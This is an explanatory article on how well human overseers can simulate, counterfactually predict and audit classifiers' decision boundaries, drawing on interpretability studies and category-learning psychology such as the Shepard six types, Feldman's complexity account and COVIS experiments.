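# Which decision boundaries human overseers can simulate and audit

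## What does it mean to simulate or audit a decision boundary?

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals. It uses features, which are measured properties of each case, such as an applicant's income or number of late payments. If each feature is one axis of a space, every case is a point in that space, and the decision boundary is the line or surface where the classifier's output changes. One short sentence can completely describe some boundaries, but the boundary of a large neural network usually has no short description.

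An overseer is a person responsible for checking a model's decisions, either one at a time or as a general policy. How well overseers can do this depends partly on the shape of the decision boundary, and two groups of researchers have run relevant experiments. Psychologists study how people learn categories, usually from examples. Computer scientists study how people work with machine-learning models that their designers describe as interpretable. The groups seldom cite each other, and they put participants in rather different situations, so results from one don't apply directly to the other.

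### Four rules for one lender

Suppose a lender scores every applicant's income and debt in whole points from 0 to 100 and plots applicants on a chart with income along the bottom and debt up the side. The lender could use any of four rules to decide who gets a loan.

A threshold rule compares one feature with one cut-off. Here it approves if income is at least 50, so the boundary is a vertical line through the middle of the chart. Debt does not affect the decision.

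A conjunction requires two or more conditions to be true at once. Under this kind of rule, the lender approves an applicant if income is at least 50 and debt is below 50, so approvals fill only the bottom right quarter of the chart and the boundary forms a corner.

An exclusive-or rule approves when exactly one of two conditions holds, in this case when either income or debt is at least 50, but not both. Approvals fill the bottom right quarter, where income is high and debt is low, and the top left quarter, where income is low and debt is high.

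A weighted sum multiplies each feature by a number, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. The lender's rule, which approves if income exceeds debt, is a weighted sum with weights of +1 for income and −1 for debt and a cut-off of 0. Its boundary is the diagonal of the chart.

Two applicants show how far the rules differ. One has an income of 60 and a debt of 55, written (60, 55), and the other has (45, 20).

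| Rule | (60, 55) | (45, 20) | Smallest changes to one feature that flip the answer for (60, 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | approve | refuse | income down to 49 |
| Conjunction | refuse | refuse | debt down to 49 |
| Exclusive-or | refuse | refuse | debt down to 49, or income down to 49 |
| Weighted sum | approve | approve | income down to 55, or debt up to 60 |

In the exclusive-or row, the lender refuses the applicant at (60, 55) but would have approved the same person on a lower income. This is an extreme case of an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A debt of 50 or more turns approval into refusal for people with high incomes, and refusal into approval for people with low incomes. Income alone is therefore useless for predicting the decision, because the rule approves about half of all possible applicants on either side of the income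 cut-off. The conjunction has a milder interaction, since debt matters only once income reaches 50. The weighted sum has no interaction in its total, because each point of debt takes off one point whatever the income.

### Simulatability, and why no family of models has it for free

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out a model's output for a given input in reasonable time. The idea owes much to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. The person should be able to use the input and the model's parameters to "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". All four of the lender's rules meet this standard, since none needs more than two comparisons or a subtraction.

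"Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton's argument depends on it having limits. People may disagree about whether a minute or an hour is reasonable, but nobody is going to work through a billion multiplications. Weighted sums, decision trees (which compare one feature at a time and follow branches to an answer), and rule-based systems such as decision sets (which consist of separate if-then rules) can all grow without limit. Each family contains models that no person could simulate, so no family is interpretable in itself. A very deep tree may well be less transparent than a compact neural network.

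This seems correct, but it doesn't establish whether a small tree is easier to follow than a small weighted sum, or at what size each becomes too hard to follow. Only experiments with people can answer those questions.

Lipton points out that a model's size can mean the size of the whole model or the amount of computation needed for one decision. A full decision tree with ten levels contains 1,023 comparisons, but any one applicant passes through only ten. A weighted sum over 1,023 features has no such shortcut if someone needs the exact total. The short path helps an employee handling one application. It is much less help to an employee who has to approve the tree as a policy, because that person has to consider all 1,024 possible paths.

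Lipton separates simulatability from decomposability, the property that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A model can have either without the other. A long weighted sum may have only readable parts and still be too long for a person to add up. Readable parts can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age or weak immunity.

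Designers call a model interpretable by construction when its own form is supposed to be understandable, without a separate explanation added afterwards. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, and Lipton notes that the company gives interpretability as a reason. Researchers still label whole families of models as interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen methods on 216 datasets and classified each under one main kind of interpretability, with decision trees as "simulatable" and linear and logistic regression as "decomposable". The study used sparsity and tree size as stand-ins for interpretability and did not test people, which is understandable for a benchmark of predictive performance with more than 700,000 training runs.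 But by Lipton's argument, such labels cannot be applied to whole families. Interpretability by construction does guarantee that the explanation is the model itself and not an approximation of it. That is useful, though an exact explanation can still be too long for anyone to follow.

### Forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and audit

Later researchers mostly measure simulatability by whether people's predictions are correct. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) counts a model as simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, even without stepping through the calculation. Its two tests come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which also sorts evaluations by how closely the people and tasks resemble real use. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) still treats both tests as standard.

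Forward simulation is the task of predicting the model's answer for a new case. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the prediction should match the model's output whether or not that output is correct. An overseer of the conjunction who expects the applicant at (60, 55) to repay the loan must still predict that the model will refuse it. In an experiment, a person who knows something about lending can score well on an accurate model by guessing who will repay, without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal prevented this by balancing the cases their model got right against those it got wrong.

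Counterfactual simulation has two versions. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's, a person has to say what must change in a case for the model to give a different answer. In Hase and Bansal's, the researchers change the case and the person predicts the new answer. The second version is easier to run on a large scale and probably easier for the person too, since someone who can see the model only has to do forward simulation on a second case rather than search for a change that would alter the answer.

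Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, watched students look for a change in the features that would flip a decision. Given a list of weights, some worked out how far the total was from the cut-off, picked a feature with a large weight, and divided the distance by that weight. Given a decision tree, some moved a feature across the cut-off at the top of the tree, and others changed the outcome of the last comparison on the path. In the larger experiment that followed, people were less accurate on counterfactual tasks than on forward ones.

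Auditing a model means checking whether it makes wrong or unacceptable decisions, in one case or anywhere in its range. Unlike simulation, an audit needs a standard for what the model ought to do. It may also need a view of the whole boundary. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local understanding, such as why the model rejected one application, from global understanding of the patterns in its decisions, and they suggest that bias detection calls for the global kind. Someone checking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours understanding the model, while someone making a bedside decision has to understand it quickly.

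The lending rules show that an overseer can have one of these abilities without the others. Both the conjunction and the exclusive-or refuse the applicants at (60, 55) and (45, 20), so an overseer who believes that the lender uses the conjunction, when it uses the exclusive-or, will predict both refusals correctly. But the same overseer will answer a counterfactual question incorrectly. If the income of the applicant at (60, 55) fell to 49, the overseer would still expect a refusal, but the exclusive-or would approve the loan. An audit will also miss the fault unless someone checks the top left of the chart, the only region where the two rules disagree. There the exclusive-or approves an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 80. If such people rarely apply, an overseer could predict the lender's decisions accurately for years without seeing the fault.

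Conversely, a person who sees the lender approve the applicant at (20, 80) can tell that something is wrong without knowing the rule.

Experiments give some support to treating the tasks as separate. Hase and Bansal tested 32 trained undergraduates on neural networks that classified film reviews and personal income records. Explanations that matched each case with the most similar of a set of stored examples raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by about 9.5 percentage points. Accuracy on forward questions fell by 2.6 points, well within the margin of error. This evidence is only suggestive, because the counterfactual gain was the only statistically significant result among ten such comparisons. On audit, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) that a visible model with few features was easier to simulate,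 but that seeing inside a model made people worse at catching its large mistakes.

There is a parallel for computers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, took models with yes-or-no features and worked out how the effort of answering a question grows with the size of the model. They compared linear models, which are weighted sums, with decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees, on three questions:

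- What is the smallest change that flips the answer? A computer can find this efficiently for both kinds of model.
- What is the smallest set of the case's features that settles the answer, whatever the others are? For the applicant at (60, 55) under the conjunction, the high debt is enough. Linear models allow an efficient method. For decision diagrams the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays within a polynomial of the model's size.
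- How many of the possible cases that share certain features does the model approve? Here the order reverses. Counting is efficient for decision diagrams, and for linear models it belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still.

So even for a machine, whether trees or weights are easier to interpret depends on which question the overseer wants answered. The results concern worst-case growth in computation, which matters little to an overseer with a tree of seven comparisons. Barceló and colleagues do not offer their measure as the right definition of interpretability, and it can't replace tests with people.

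### Learning, reading and recalling

Experiments also differ in what people have in front of them, and this is easy to miss when comparing results.

In most psychological experiments on categories, people learn the boundary from labelled examples without being told the rule. A loan officer who works alongside a vendor's secret model is in the same position. Both must choose among rules that all fit the examples they have seen. If the lender approves the applicant at (60, 55) and refuses the one at (45, 20), the threshold rule is the only one of the four that fits. But a real learner isn't given a list of four rules, and those two cases would also fit an income cut-off of 46, a cut-off of 58, or a rule that approves when income and debt together exceed 100.

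An officer with the rule printed on a card only has to apply it, not infer it, which can remove the main difficulty of learning a rule. The printed exclusive-or takes two comparisons for any applicant, and the printed conjunction takes at most two, so if people find one much harder to learn, they won't necessarily find it much harder to use from the card.

Recall is a separate task, in which the officer studied the rule in a training session some months ago and now works without the card. Exact cut-offs are easy to forget. One student in the study by Rawshan and colleagues, working from memory, compared a value with 0.56 when the tree's cut-off was 0.72.

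Many user studies blend these situations. Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 cases together with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for new cases and could not look back. Afterwards they returned to the same 16 cases, now with explanations, and made their predictions again. A low score at the end could mean that the explanations were poor, that people generalised badly from 16 cases, or that they forgot what they had read. Rawshan and colleagues kept reading and recall separate by testing the same people with the explanation on screen and with it hidden. Decision trees were harder to recall than to read, and weights showed no such drop. (What people read there was a simplified tree or list of weights that approximated a small neural network, and not the network itself.)

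### Who the overseers are

Overseers are often employees of the organisation that uses the model, and in the European Union the AI Act sets out what they must be able to do when the system counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Commission's *Article 14* page requires the system to be provided to them in a form that lets them understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it automatically, override it and stop it. These tasks are closer to audit than to simulation. The Commission's *Essential Services* guidance lists a credit score based on payment behaviour and income as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the duties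 do not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and most of the technical standards that will specify them are still in development.

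## Which combinations of yes-or-no features do people learn easily?

Three of the lender's four rules need only yes-or-no facts about an applicant: whether income is at least 50 and whether debt is at least 50. For more than sixty years, psychologists have studied how people learn such rules, usually with simple shapes in place of loan applicants. Much of this work goes back to an experiment that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published in 1961.

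### Six ways to split eight objects

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins used eight objects that differed in three features, each with two possible values, such as shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). The experimenter split the objects into two categories of four without explaining why. Learners saw one object at a time, guessed its category and found out whether they were right, until they stopped making mistakes.

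Houser (2024), in *A boundedly rational model for category learning*, counts 70 ways to make the split, which fall into only six types with different structures. Sorting by colour, for instance, has the same structure as sorting by shape. The table gives one example of each type and describes only one of its two categories. The remaining four objects form the other category.

| Type | Members of the category | Best score from one feature alone |
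|---|---|---|
| I | all squares | 100% |
| II | black squares and white triangles | 50% |
| III | all squares except the small white one, plus the small black triangle | 75% |
| IV | all squares except the small white one, plus the large black triangle | 75% |
| V | all squares except the small white one, plus the small white triangle | 75% |
| VI | large black square, small white square, small black triangle, large white triangle | 50% |

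Type I depends on one feature, like the lender's threshold rule once the learner knows the cut-off. Type II is an exclusive-or. Its members are the objects that are square or white but not both, and size is irrelevant.

In Types III, IV and V all three features matter, and a learner can use a rule about shape plus one exception in each category. Type IV also has a simpler description, in which an object belongs if it has at least two of the properties square, black and large. This is a weighted sum in which each property counts for one point and the cut-off is two.

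In Type VI, no single feature or pair of features helps predict an object's category. Most people who solve it seem to memorise the objects one by one, but they could also use what Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, call the odd-even rule. The learner memorises one object and counts the features in which a new object differs from it. If the count is one or three, the new object goes in the opposite category, and if it is two, in the same one. So changing any one feature of any object changes its category. Someone who knew only this could predict how changing one feature would affect a Type VI classifier's answer, without being able to classify any object.

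Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied only rules that split the eight objects into two groups of four, so they did not test a conjunction like the lender's. "Black and square", for example, picks out only two of the eight objects.

### The usual order of difficulty

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found that people learned Type I most easily, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally Type VI. They had only six participants. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated the experiment with 120 students in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*. Each student attempted two problems, so 40 people attempted each type. A problem ended when the student completed four rounds of the eight objects without a mistake, or after 400 trials.

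The order was the same. Assuming that students who finished early would have made no further mistakes, the average error rate over 400 trials was 1.0% for Type I, 3.2% for Type II, 6.1% for Type III, 6.5% for Type IV, 7.5% for Type V and 14.3% for Type VI. That is about 4 mistakes per person on Type I, 13 on Type II and 57 on Type VI. The differences among Types III, IV and V were not statistically significant.

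Students learned the split in all but 6 of the 240 attempts. Those six ran out of trials, and four of them were on Type VI. With eight objects and enough time, students can learn any split, but the type affects how long they need. They took an average of 44 trials on Type I, 85 on Type II and between 122 and 134 on Types III to V.

The experiment became famous among psychologists because of where Type II ranked in difficulty. The students made half as many mistakes on it as on Type IV. If people sorted a new object by its overall resemblance to objects they had already seen, an exclusive-or like Type II should be hard, because for any object in it, three others differ in just one feature, and two of those three belong to the other category. Type IV should be easier, because its large black square is in the same category as all three of its near neighbours.

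Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins suggested that attention was the reason. A learner who notices that size makes no difference in Type II can ignore it and consider only the four combinations of shape and colour. In Types III to V, the learner can't ignore any of the features. Nosofsky and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of learning to their data, and the results supported the idea that a model must include a way to direct attention to particular features.

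### When the exclusive-or loses its advantage

When the experiment moved online, people made about as many errors on Type II as on Types III to V. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* (Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis, 2013) tested all six types with 228 people from Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants learned Type I about as fast as the students had. On the other types they did worse than the students, and many never mastered the problem.

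Crump and colleagues tested whether pay affected learning by giving one new group a flat $0.75 and another $2 plus a bonus of up to $2.50 for correct answers. Higher pay reduced the number of people who quit halfway but made little difference to how well those who finished learned.

Checking that people had understood the task helped more. Some participants in the first experiment had believed the rule changed from one block of trials to the next. In a third experiment, 200 people had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they could start. Their results on Types I and IV came close to the laboratory ones, but they still learned Type II more slowly than the students had, at roughly the same rate as Type IV. However, more people mastered Type II within the ten blocks allowed (73%) than Type IV (56%) or Type VI (45%). Everyone mastered Type I.

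In experiments also published in 2013, Kurtz and colleagues argued that the advantage of Type II depends on how strongly the instructions encourage people to look for a rule they can put into words. They also found that Type II can become harder than Type IV when people can't easily name the values of a feature. Morgan and Johansen list further exceptions. Type II was harder than Types III and IV when the features were difficult to perceive separately, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, and harder than Type IV when people learned the categories incidentally.

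Morgan and Johansen encountered the problem of names in their own first experiment, in which students sorted drawings of rocket ships that had wide or narrow wings, a long or short stripe and a large or small booster. By the end of training, the students did significantly worse on Types II, V and VI than Nosofsky's students had. For a second experiment, Morgan and Johansen changed the features to a blue or green stripe, a pointed or rounded nose and wide or narrow wings, and gave the categories shorter names. Learning of Type II improved, but Types II and V still did not clearly differ in difficulty. Type I remained the easiest and Type VI the hardest.

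The easiest and hardest types are therefore well established, but the rank of Type II is not. An overseer learning from examples will probably spot an exclusive-or more easily when the features have familiar names ("owns a home", "missed a payment") and they expect to find a rule than when the features are labelled with codes and they are learning the model's behaviour while busy with other work.

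### Does difficulty follow the length of the shortest formula?

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed a single explanation for the whole order. He claimed that the difficulty of learning a category is proportional to the length of the shortest formula that defines it using only "and", "or" and "not", where length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature.

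For every type, listing the four members with their three features each takes twelve feature mentions. The types differ in how much this list can be shortened.

- For Type I, the list contains black squares in both sizes and white squares in both sizes. Size makes no difference, so it drops out and leaves "square and black, or square and white". Now colour makes no difference either. What remains is "square", with a length of 1.
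- For Type II, size drops out in the same way and leaves "square and black, or triangle and white". Nothing more will go, so the length is 4.
- For Type VI, no two members differ in only one feature, so nothing drops out. The best one can do is to mention each shape once: "square and (black and large, or white and small), or triangle and (black and small, or white and large)". The length is 10.

Feldman gives Types III, IV and V a length of 6 each, so the lengths of the six types are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the classic order. The conjunction "black and square", which is not one of the six types, has a length of 2, between the single feature (1) and the exclusive-or (4).

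To test the idea more widely, Feldman showed 215 people drawings of amoebas that varied in three or four yes-or-no features, using 41 kinds of category. Participants saw all the members and non-members on one screen for a limited time (20 seconds for a category with four members) and then classified the same objects from memory, rather than learning by trial and error. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People also did better when the smaller group was labeled "examples" than when the larger group was. Feldman uses this to explain an old finding that "and" rules are easier to learn than "or" rules with equally long formulas, since fewer objects satisfy an "and" rule.

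In *The logic of human learning* (*Nature*, 2000), Nick Chater called Feldman's result important but noted that it covered a restricted kind of concept. Even for such concepts, formula length and labelling together explained only about half of the variation in accuracy. Feldman reports that much of the unexplained variation was in the categories with four features.

A second problem is that two of Feldman's six lengths are too long. Finding the shortest formula is very hard to compute in general, so Feldman used approximate methods, which missed shorter formulas for Types III and IV. Type III consists of the objects that are "square and large, or black and small", which has a length of 4. Type IV consists of those that are "square and (black or large), or black and large", which has a length of 5. Readers can check both formulas against the table above. The corrected lengths for Types I to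 VI are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6, and 10, so the theory no longer predicts that Type II is easier than Type III, but Nosofsky's students made about half as many mistakes on Type II as on Type III.

The count also depends on which terms the formula may use. If "exactly one of" is available as a basic term, Type II needs only two mentions, and Type VI, which uses it twice, needs only three. It is hard to say which terms people think in. Most of Morgan and Johansen's participants never learned Type VI, but 21% of those who did gave a description that clearly matched the odd-even rule. Those participants had a much shorter description of the category than Feldman's formula.

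The experiments on names and instructions are the most serious problem for using formula length to predict how hard a rule is to learn. An exclusive-or is harder or easier to learn depending on whether the features are colours or stripe lengths, and on what the experimenter says beforehand, even though its formula stays the same. Length is still a fair guide to the extremes, since single-feature rules have the shortest formulas and Type VI the longest, but it ranks the rules in between poorly.

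### Are categories easier to learn if a weighted sum can separate them?

A pair of categories is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the features puts every object on the correct side of a threshold. Of the six types, only I and IV are linearly separable. In Nosofsky's data, Type IV was harder than Type II and no easier or harder than Types III and V. If people naturally judged objects by adding up points for each feature, Type IV should have been clearly easier than all three.

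This comparison is a little unfair, because the types also differ in other ways, including how closely the members of a category resemble each other. *Linear separability in classification learning* (Medin and Schwanenflugel, 1981) compared separable with non-separable categories in four experiments and found no evidence that separability was a major constraint on learning. The last two experiments used pairs of categories matched for average resemblance, both within each category and between the two.

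Researchers used this result for decades as evidence against theories in which people compare each object with an average member of the category. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020) point out in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint* that the evidence for it was weak. In the fourth experiment, two groups of 16 people sorted photographs of faces by hair colour, hair length and smile. Only 11 of the 32 reached the standard for having learned the categories, so the failure to find a difference between the groups proves very little. Those with the non-separable categories got 65% right overall, about what they would have got by using a rule based on one feature.

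Levering and colleagues ran the comparison again with 270 students, geometric shapes and longer training. Each category now had three members. The separable pair followed the two-out-of-three rule of Type IV, but training left out the two clearest cases, the object with all three properties and the object with none. The non-separable pair had the same average resemblances but included one exception in each category. Students found the non-separable pair easier, getting 80.6% right during training, against 74.5% for the separable pair, and 92.3% against 83.8% in the test afterwards.

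In the test, Levering and colleagues also showed students the two objects left out of training. These are the easiest cases for anyone who has learned the two-out-of-three rule. But the students with separable categories sorted them at chance, even the 67 who made no mistakes on the six training objects. Those 67 could reproduce every decision they had seen without having learned the weighted sum behind those decisions, like the overseer who mistook the lender's exclusive-or for a conjunction.

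These findings rule out the strong claim that people can learn two categories only if a weighted sum of the features separates them. They do not show that categories separable in this way are always harder to learn. The categories tested had only three or four members, few enough to memorise, and those members had little in common. *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) repeated earlier studies using categories that were more distinct and had more members, and found signs that separability mattered more. Levering and colleagues accept that their result may not extend to larger sets or to features that vary continuously.

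The puzzles may also not represent ordinary problems well. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, examined a standard collection of real classification datasets and found that most were close to linear and depended largely on a few features. They argue that human learning is adapted to problems like these. That would fit with how quickly people learn Type I, which depends on a single feature, but it is harder to reconcile with the lack of any advantage for Type IV, which a linear boundary can solve.

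### People try one feature first

In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked how 87 people learned to sort drawings of bees by wing length, body pattern and number of legs. In each problem, a rule about a single feature would sort some bees correctly but not all. Participants learned the bees that fitted such a rule sooner than the exceptions. Nosofsky and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Types III, IV and V, where people made the most errors on the exceptions.

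Rubruck and colleagues also estimated which rule each person was using at each moment, and measured the rule's complexity by how often changing one feature would change the answer. The rules became more complex during training, both in people and in small neural networks that learned the same task.

Some people never get past the first stage. In one condition of Morgan and Johansen's first experiment, learners saw a rocket's category and two of its features and had to supply the third feature. On Type V, about half of them kept using a simple rule for long stretches. The rule was right 75% of the time, and they kept getting the same two rockets wrong. Far fewer learners did this when the features were easier to name.

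People may also build more complicated rules from one-feature rules. Shah, Schlegelmilch and von Helversen (2025), in *Learning Type I and Type II regularities*, describe a model in which a person learns an exclusive-or as two simple rules and switches between them. For example, if an object is black, it goes in category A if it is small and B if it is large. If it is white, the categories are reversed. These rules form a small decision tree, with colour at the top and size below.

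When nobody corrects them, people strongly prefer to group objects by a single feature, and in most earlier experiments without feedback they seemed unable to learn anything more complex. Doan and Vigo (2025), in *Constructing concepts without feedback*, found that people can get past this limit without being told whether they are right. They showed people part of a category defined by yes-or-no features and asked them to complete it. As the task went on, people chose the object that completed an exclusive-or more often and more quickly. This task was probably easier than discovering a pattern from scratch, because people could already see part of it.

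People can also keep relying on an early rule after they have learned the full one. After training, Rubruck and colleagues hid one feature of each bee and asked people to classify it anyway. They looked at the 20 participants who had mastered Type IV, the only one of the six types that lets a learner start from any of the three features. The more these participants had relied on a feature during training, the more they relied on it in this test. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because when one feature is hidden and the other two point to different categories, Type IV's two-out-of-three rule gives no answer. People have to break the tie somehow, and they seem to do it with the feature they noticed first.

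## Why is a cut-off on one measurement easier to learn than a diagonal boundary across two?

In the experiments on the six types of category, each feature had only two values. An income score can fall anywhere from 0 to 100, so a learner has to work out where the boundary lies as well as which features matter. The lender's threshold rule (approve if income is at least 50) and its weighted sum (approve if income exceeds debt) both divide the chart with one straight line, but people who learn from examples usually find a vertical or horizontal line sooner than a diagonal one. Psychologists have argued about the reason since the late 1990s.

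### The same clouds, turned by 45 degrees

Most of the evidence comes from two matched tasks. In the rule-based task, the best strategy is easy to put into words, and in the simplest version it is a cut-off on one measurement. In the information-integration task, the best strategy combines two measurements and is hard to put into words.

*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) used rectangles filled with green dots. The rectangles varied in size and dot density, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the one-feature task, average size was 36 in one category and 64 in the other. Density averaged 50 in both and varied widely. On a chart with size on the horizontal axis and density on the vertical axis, the categories form two tall, narrow clouds with a vertical boundary between them.

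Rotating the clouds by 45 degrees around the middle of the chart produces the diagonal task. One category now has an average size of 40 and density of 60, and the other has an average size of 60 and density of 40. The clouds keep their shape and distance apart, but the category depends on whether size exceeds density. A cut-off on size alone sorts almost every rectangle correctly in the first task, but only about 77% in the second.

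For a computer that fits straight lines, the two tasks are equally hard. Ashby (2026), in *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding*, cites experiments in which humans and monkeys learned the one-feature version faster, while pigeons and rats learned both versions at the same rate. Monkeys share the advantage, so it can't require language. Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, suggest that a well-developed prefrontal cortex helps humans and monkeys attend to one feature and ignore the other.

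### Two systems competing for control

The most influential explanation is COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), a theory Ashby and colleagues published in 1998. According to the theory, people learn categories in two ways, and both are active on every trial.

The explicit system tests rules. A learner picks a rule that comes readily to mind, nearly always one about a single feature, and holds it in working memory, the short-term store for information in use. The learner applies the rule, checks the feedback and adjusts the cut-off. If the rule keeps failing, the learner tries another, perhaps a conjunction. People using this system judge each feature separately (is it large? is it dense?) and join the judgements with words such as "and". A diagonal boundary requires them to compare the two quantities before making any judgement, so no rule of this kind will fit it.

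The implicit system learns without using rules. When someone sees a rectangle and presses a key, the connection between the brain's representation of the rectangle and that response stays open to change for only seconds, so feedback has to come quickly. If the feedback shows that the answer was right, a release of dopamine strengthens the connection. After hundreds of trials, the person comes to associate each region of the chart with a key.

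COVIS chooses between the two systems' answers by multiplying each system's confidence by a weight between 0 and 1 and using the answer with the larger product. A system's confidence is greater the further the stimulus lies from its boundary. The weights start at 0.99 for the explicit system and 0.01 for the implicit one. After every trial, each weight moves part of the way towards 1 if that system's answer was right and towards 0 if it was wrong, so it ends up fluctuating around the system's true accuracy. With the rotated clouds, the explicit weight would settle near 0.77 for someone using the best one-feature rule, while the implicit weight could climb higher.

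Several findings fit the theory. Ashby cites experiments in which a feedback delay of 2.5 seconds impaired learning of the diagonal, while delays of up to 10 seconds left one-feature learning unaffected. People also seem to discover one-feature rules suddenly. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) lined up learners' records from two earlier experiments at the point where each person began to answer consistently well. In one experiment, average accuracy rose from about 55% before that point to 96% after it, with nearly all of the rise between one block of six trials and the next. Simulations showed that this alignment could not have produced the jump. But COVIS doesn't reproduce the jump, because the model changes a little at a time. Neither does ALCOVE, a rival model in which people compare each new item with stored examples.

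The evidence on working memory is less consistent. COVIS implies that a second task that occupies working memory should interfere with rule-based learning but have little effect on learning a diagonal boundary. Xing and Sun (2017), in *Differential Impact of Visuospatial Working Memory on Rule-based and Information-integration Category Learning*, asked people to remember the positions of squares while they learned categories. When the memory task followed each categorisation, it harmed only rule-based learning, where accuracy in the last block was 52% instead of 74%. When people had to categorise while holding the positions in mind, only diagonal learning suffered. Placing the memory task inside the categorisation task impaired both. Xing and Sun argue that the memory task used up visual resources as well as working memory. This may be right, but it makes the COVIS prediction much harder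 to test.

### Is a conjunction the fairer comparison?

Critics of COVIS think a single learning system could explain the results. One candidate is the idea behind ALCOVE, which Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues call exemplar theory in *Categorization* (2016). The critics point out that rotating the clouds raises the number of features that matter from one to two. The diagonal may be harder simply because the learner has more to notice and remember.

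Conjunctions can help decide between the explanations because they are easy to state but need both features. If diagonal boundaries are harder to learn because they are hard to state, anything that disrupts diagonal learning should not affect conjunction learning. If they are harder because they need two features, it should disrupt both.

Deferred feedback became the main test. In 2014 a team led by J. David Smith reported that withholding feedback until the end of each block of six trials badly impaired learning of the diagonal but did not affect learning of the one-feature rule. In 2019 Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky replied with an experiment in which deferred feedback impaired learning of a conjunction rule as much as learning of the diagonal. But Smith's team had used rectangles of dots, while the reply used lines that varied in length and tilt, so the different results could be due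 to either the rule or the stimuli.

Edmunds and colleagues therefore ran five experiments using both kinds of stimuli. Each student classified 600 items. Those with deferred feedback gave six answers, then heard a high tone for each correct one and a low tone for each error. They learned how many they had got right but not which. The table shows average accuracy over the last 100 trials. Edmunds and colleagues excluded from these averages anyone who scored below 60% on those trials, as a non-learner.

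| Experiment | Stimuli and boundary | Immediate feedback | Deferred feedback | Excluded, immediate | Excluded, deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dots, one feature | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 21 |
| 1 | Dots, diagonal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 24 |
| 2a | Lines, conjunction and diagonal together | 0.82 | 0.71 | 1 of 41 | 11 of 41 |
| 2b | Lines, conjunction | 0.82 | 0.74 | 3 | 17 |
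| 3a | Dots, conjunction | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| 3a | Dots, diagonal | 0.84 | 0.70 | 4 of 22 | 11 of 20 |
| 3b | Dots, conjunction | 0.75 | 0.72 | 2 of 24 | 6 of 25 |
| 3b | Dots, diagonal | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0 of 23 | 3 of 24 |

Experiment 1 confirmed the 2014 result. With immediate feedback, accuracy was 0.85 on the one-feature rule and 0.82 on the diagonal. The difference was not statistically significant, so people can end up about equally good at both. Deferring feedback reduced accuracy by 11 points on the diagonal but only 1 point on the one-feature rule, although the one-feature learners fell behind during the first 100 trials.

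Experiments 2a and 2b supported the critics. When people classified lines, delayed feedback also made conjunctions harder to learn, and in 2a Edmunds and colleagues found no sign that it harmed conjunctions less than diagonals. In 2a they excluded 4 of the 20 people learning the conjunction with delayed feedback, and 7 of the 21 learning the diagonal. Experiment 2b tested only conjunctions, with 86 students in all.

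Experiments 3a and 3b went back to dots, and their results favoured COVIS again. Conjunction learners lost 3 or 4 points, which wasn't a significant drop in either experiment, while diagonal learners lost 12 to 14.

In Experiment 3a, the figure of 0.70 for the diagonal with deferred feedback excludes the 11 of 20 people who learned little or nothing, so it understates the harm done by deferring feedback. Edmunds and colleagues found the same overall pattern with a different exclusion rule, though.

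Neither theory explains all five experiments. COVIS doesn't explain why late feedback should impair learning of conjunctions with lines but not with dots. Counting features doesn't explain why, with dots, late feedback should impair learning of the diagonal more than the conjunction. Edmunds and colleagues consider whether dots make it hard to see two separate features, so people settle for a one-feature rule in the conjunction task, where late feedback does little harm. But people should then settle for a one-feature rule in the diagonal task too.

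A rule can also be easy to state but hard to find. With dots and immediate feedback, students averaged about 8 points lower on the conjunction than on the diagonal. So the advantage over the diagonal applies to cut-offs on one feature, not to every rule that people can put into words.

### What happens when people are told the rule?

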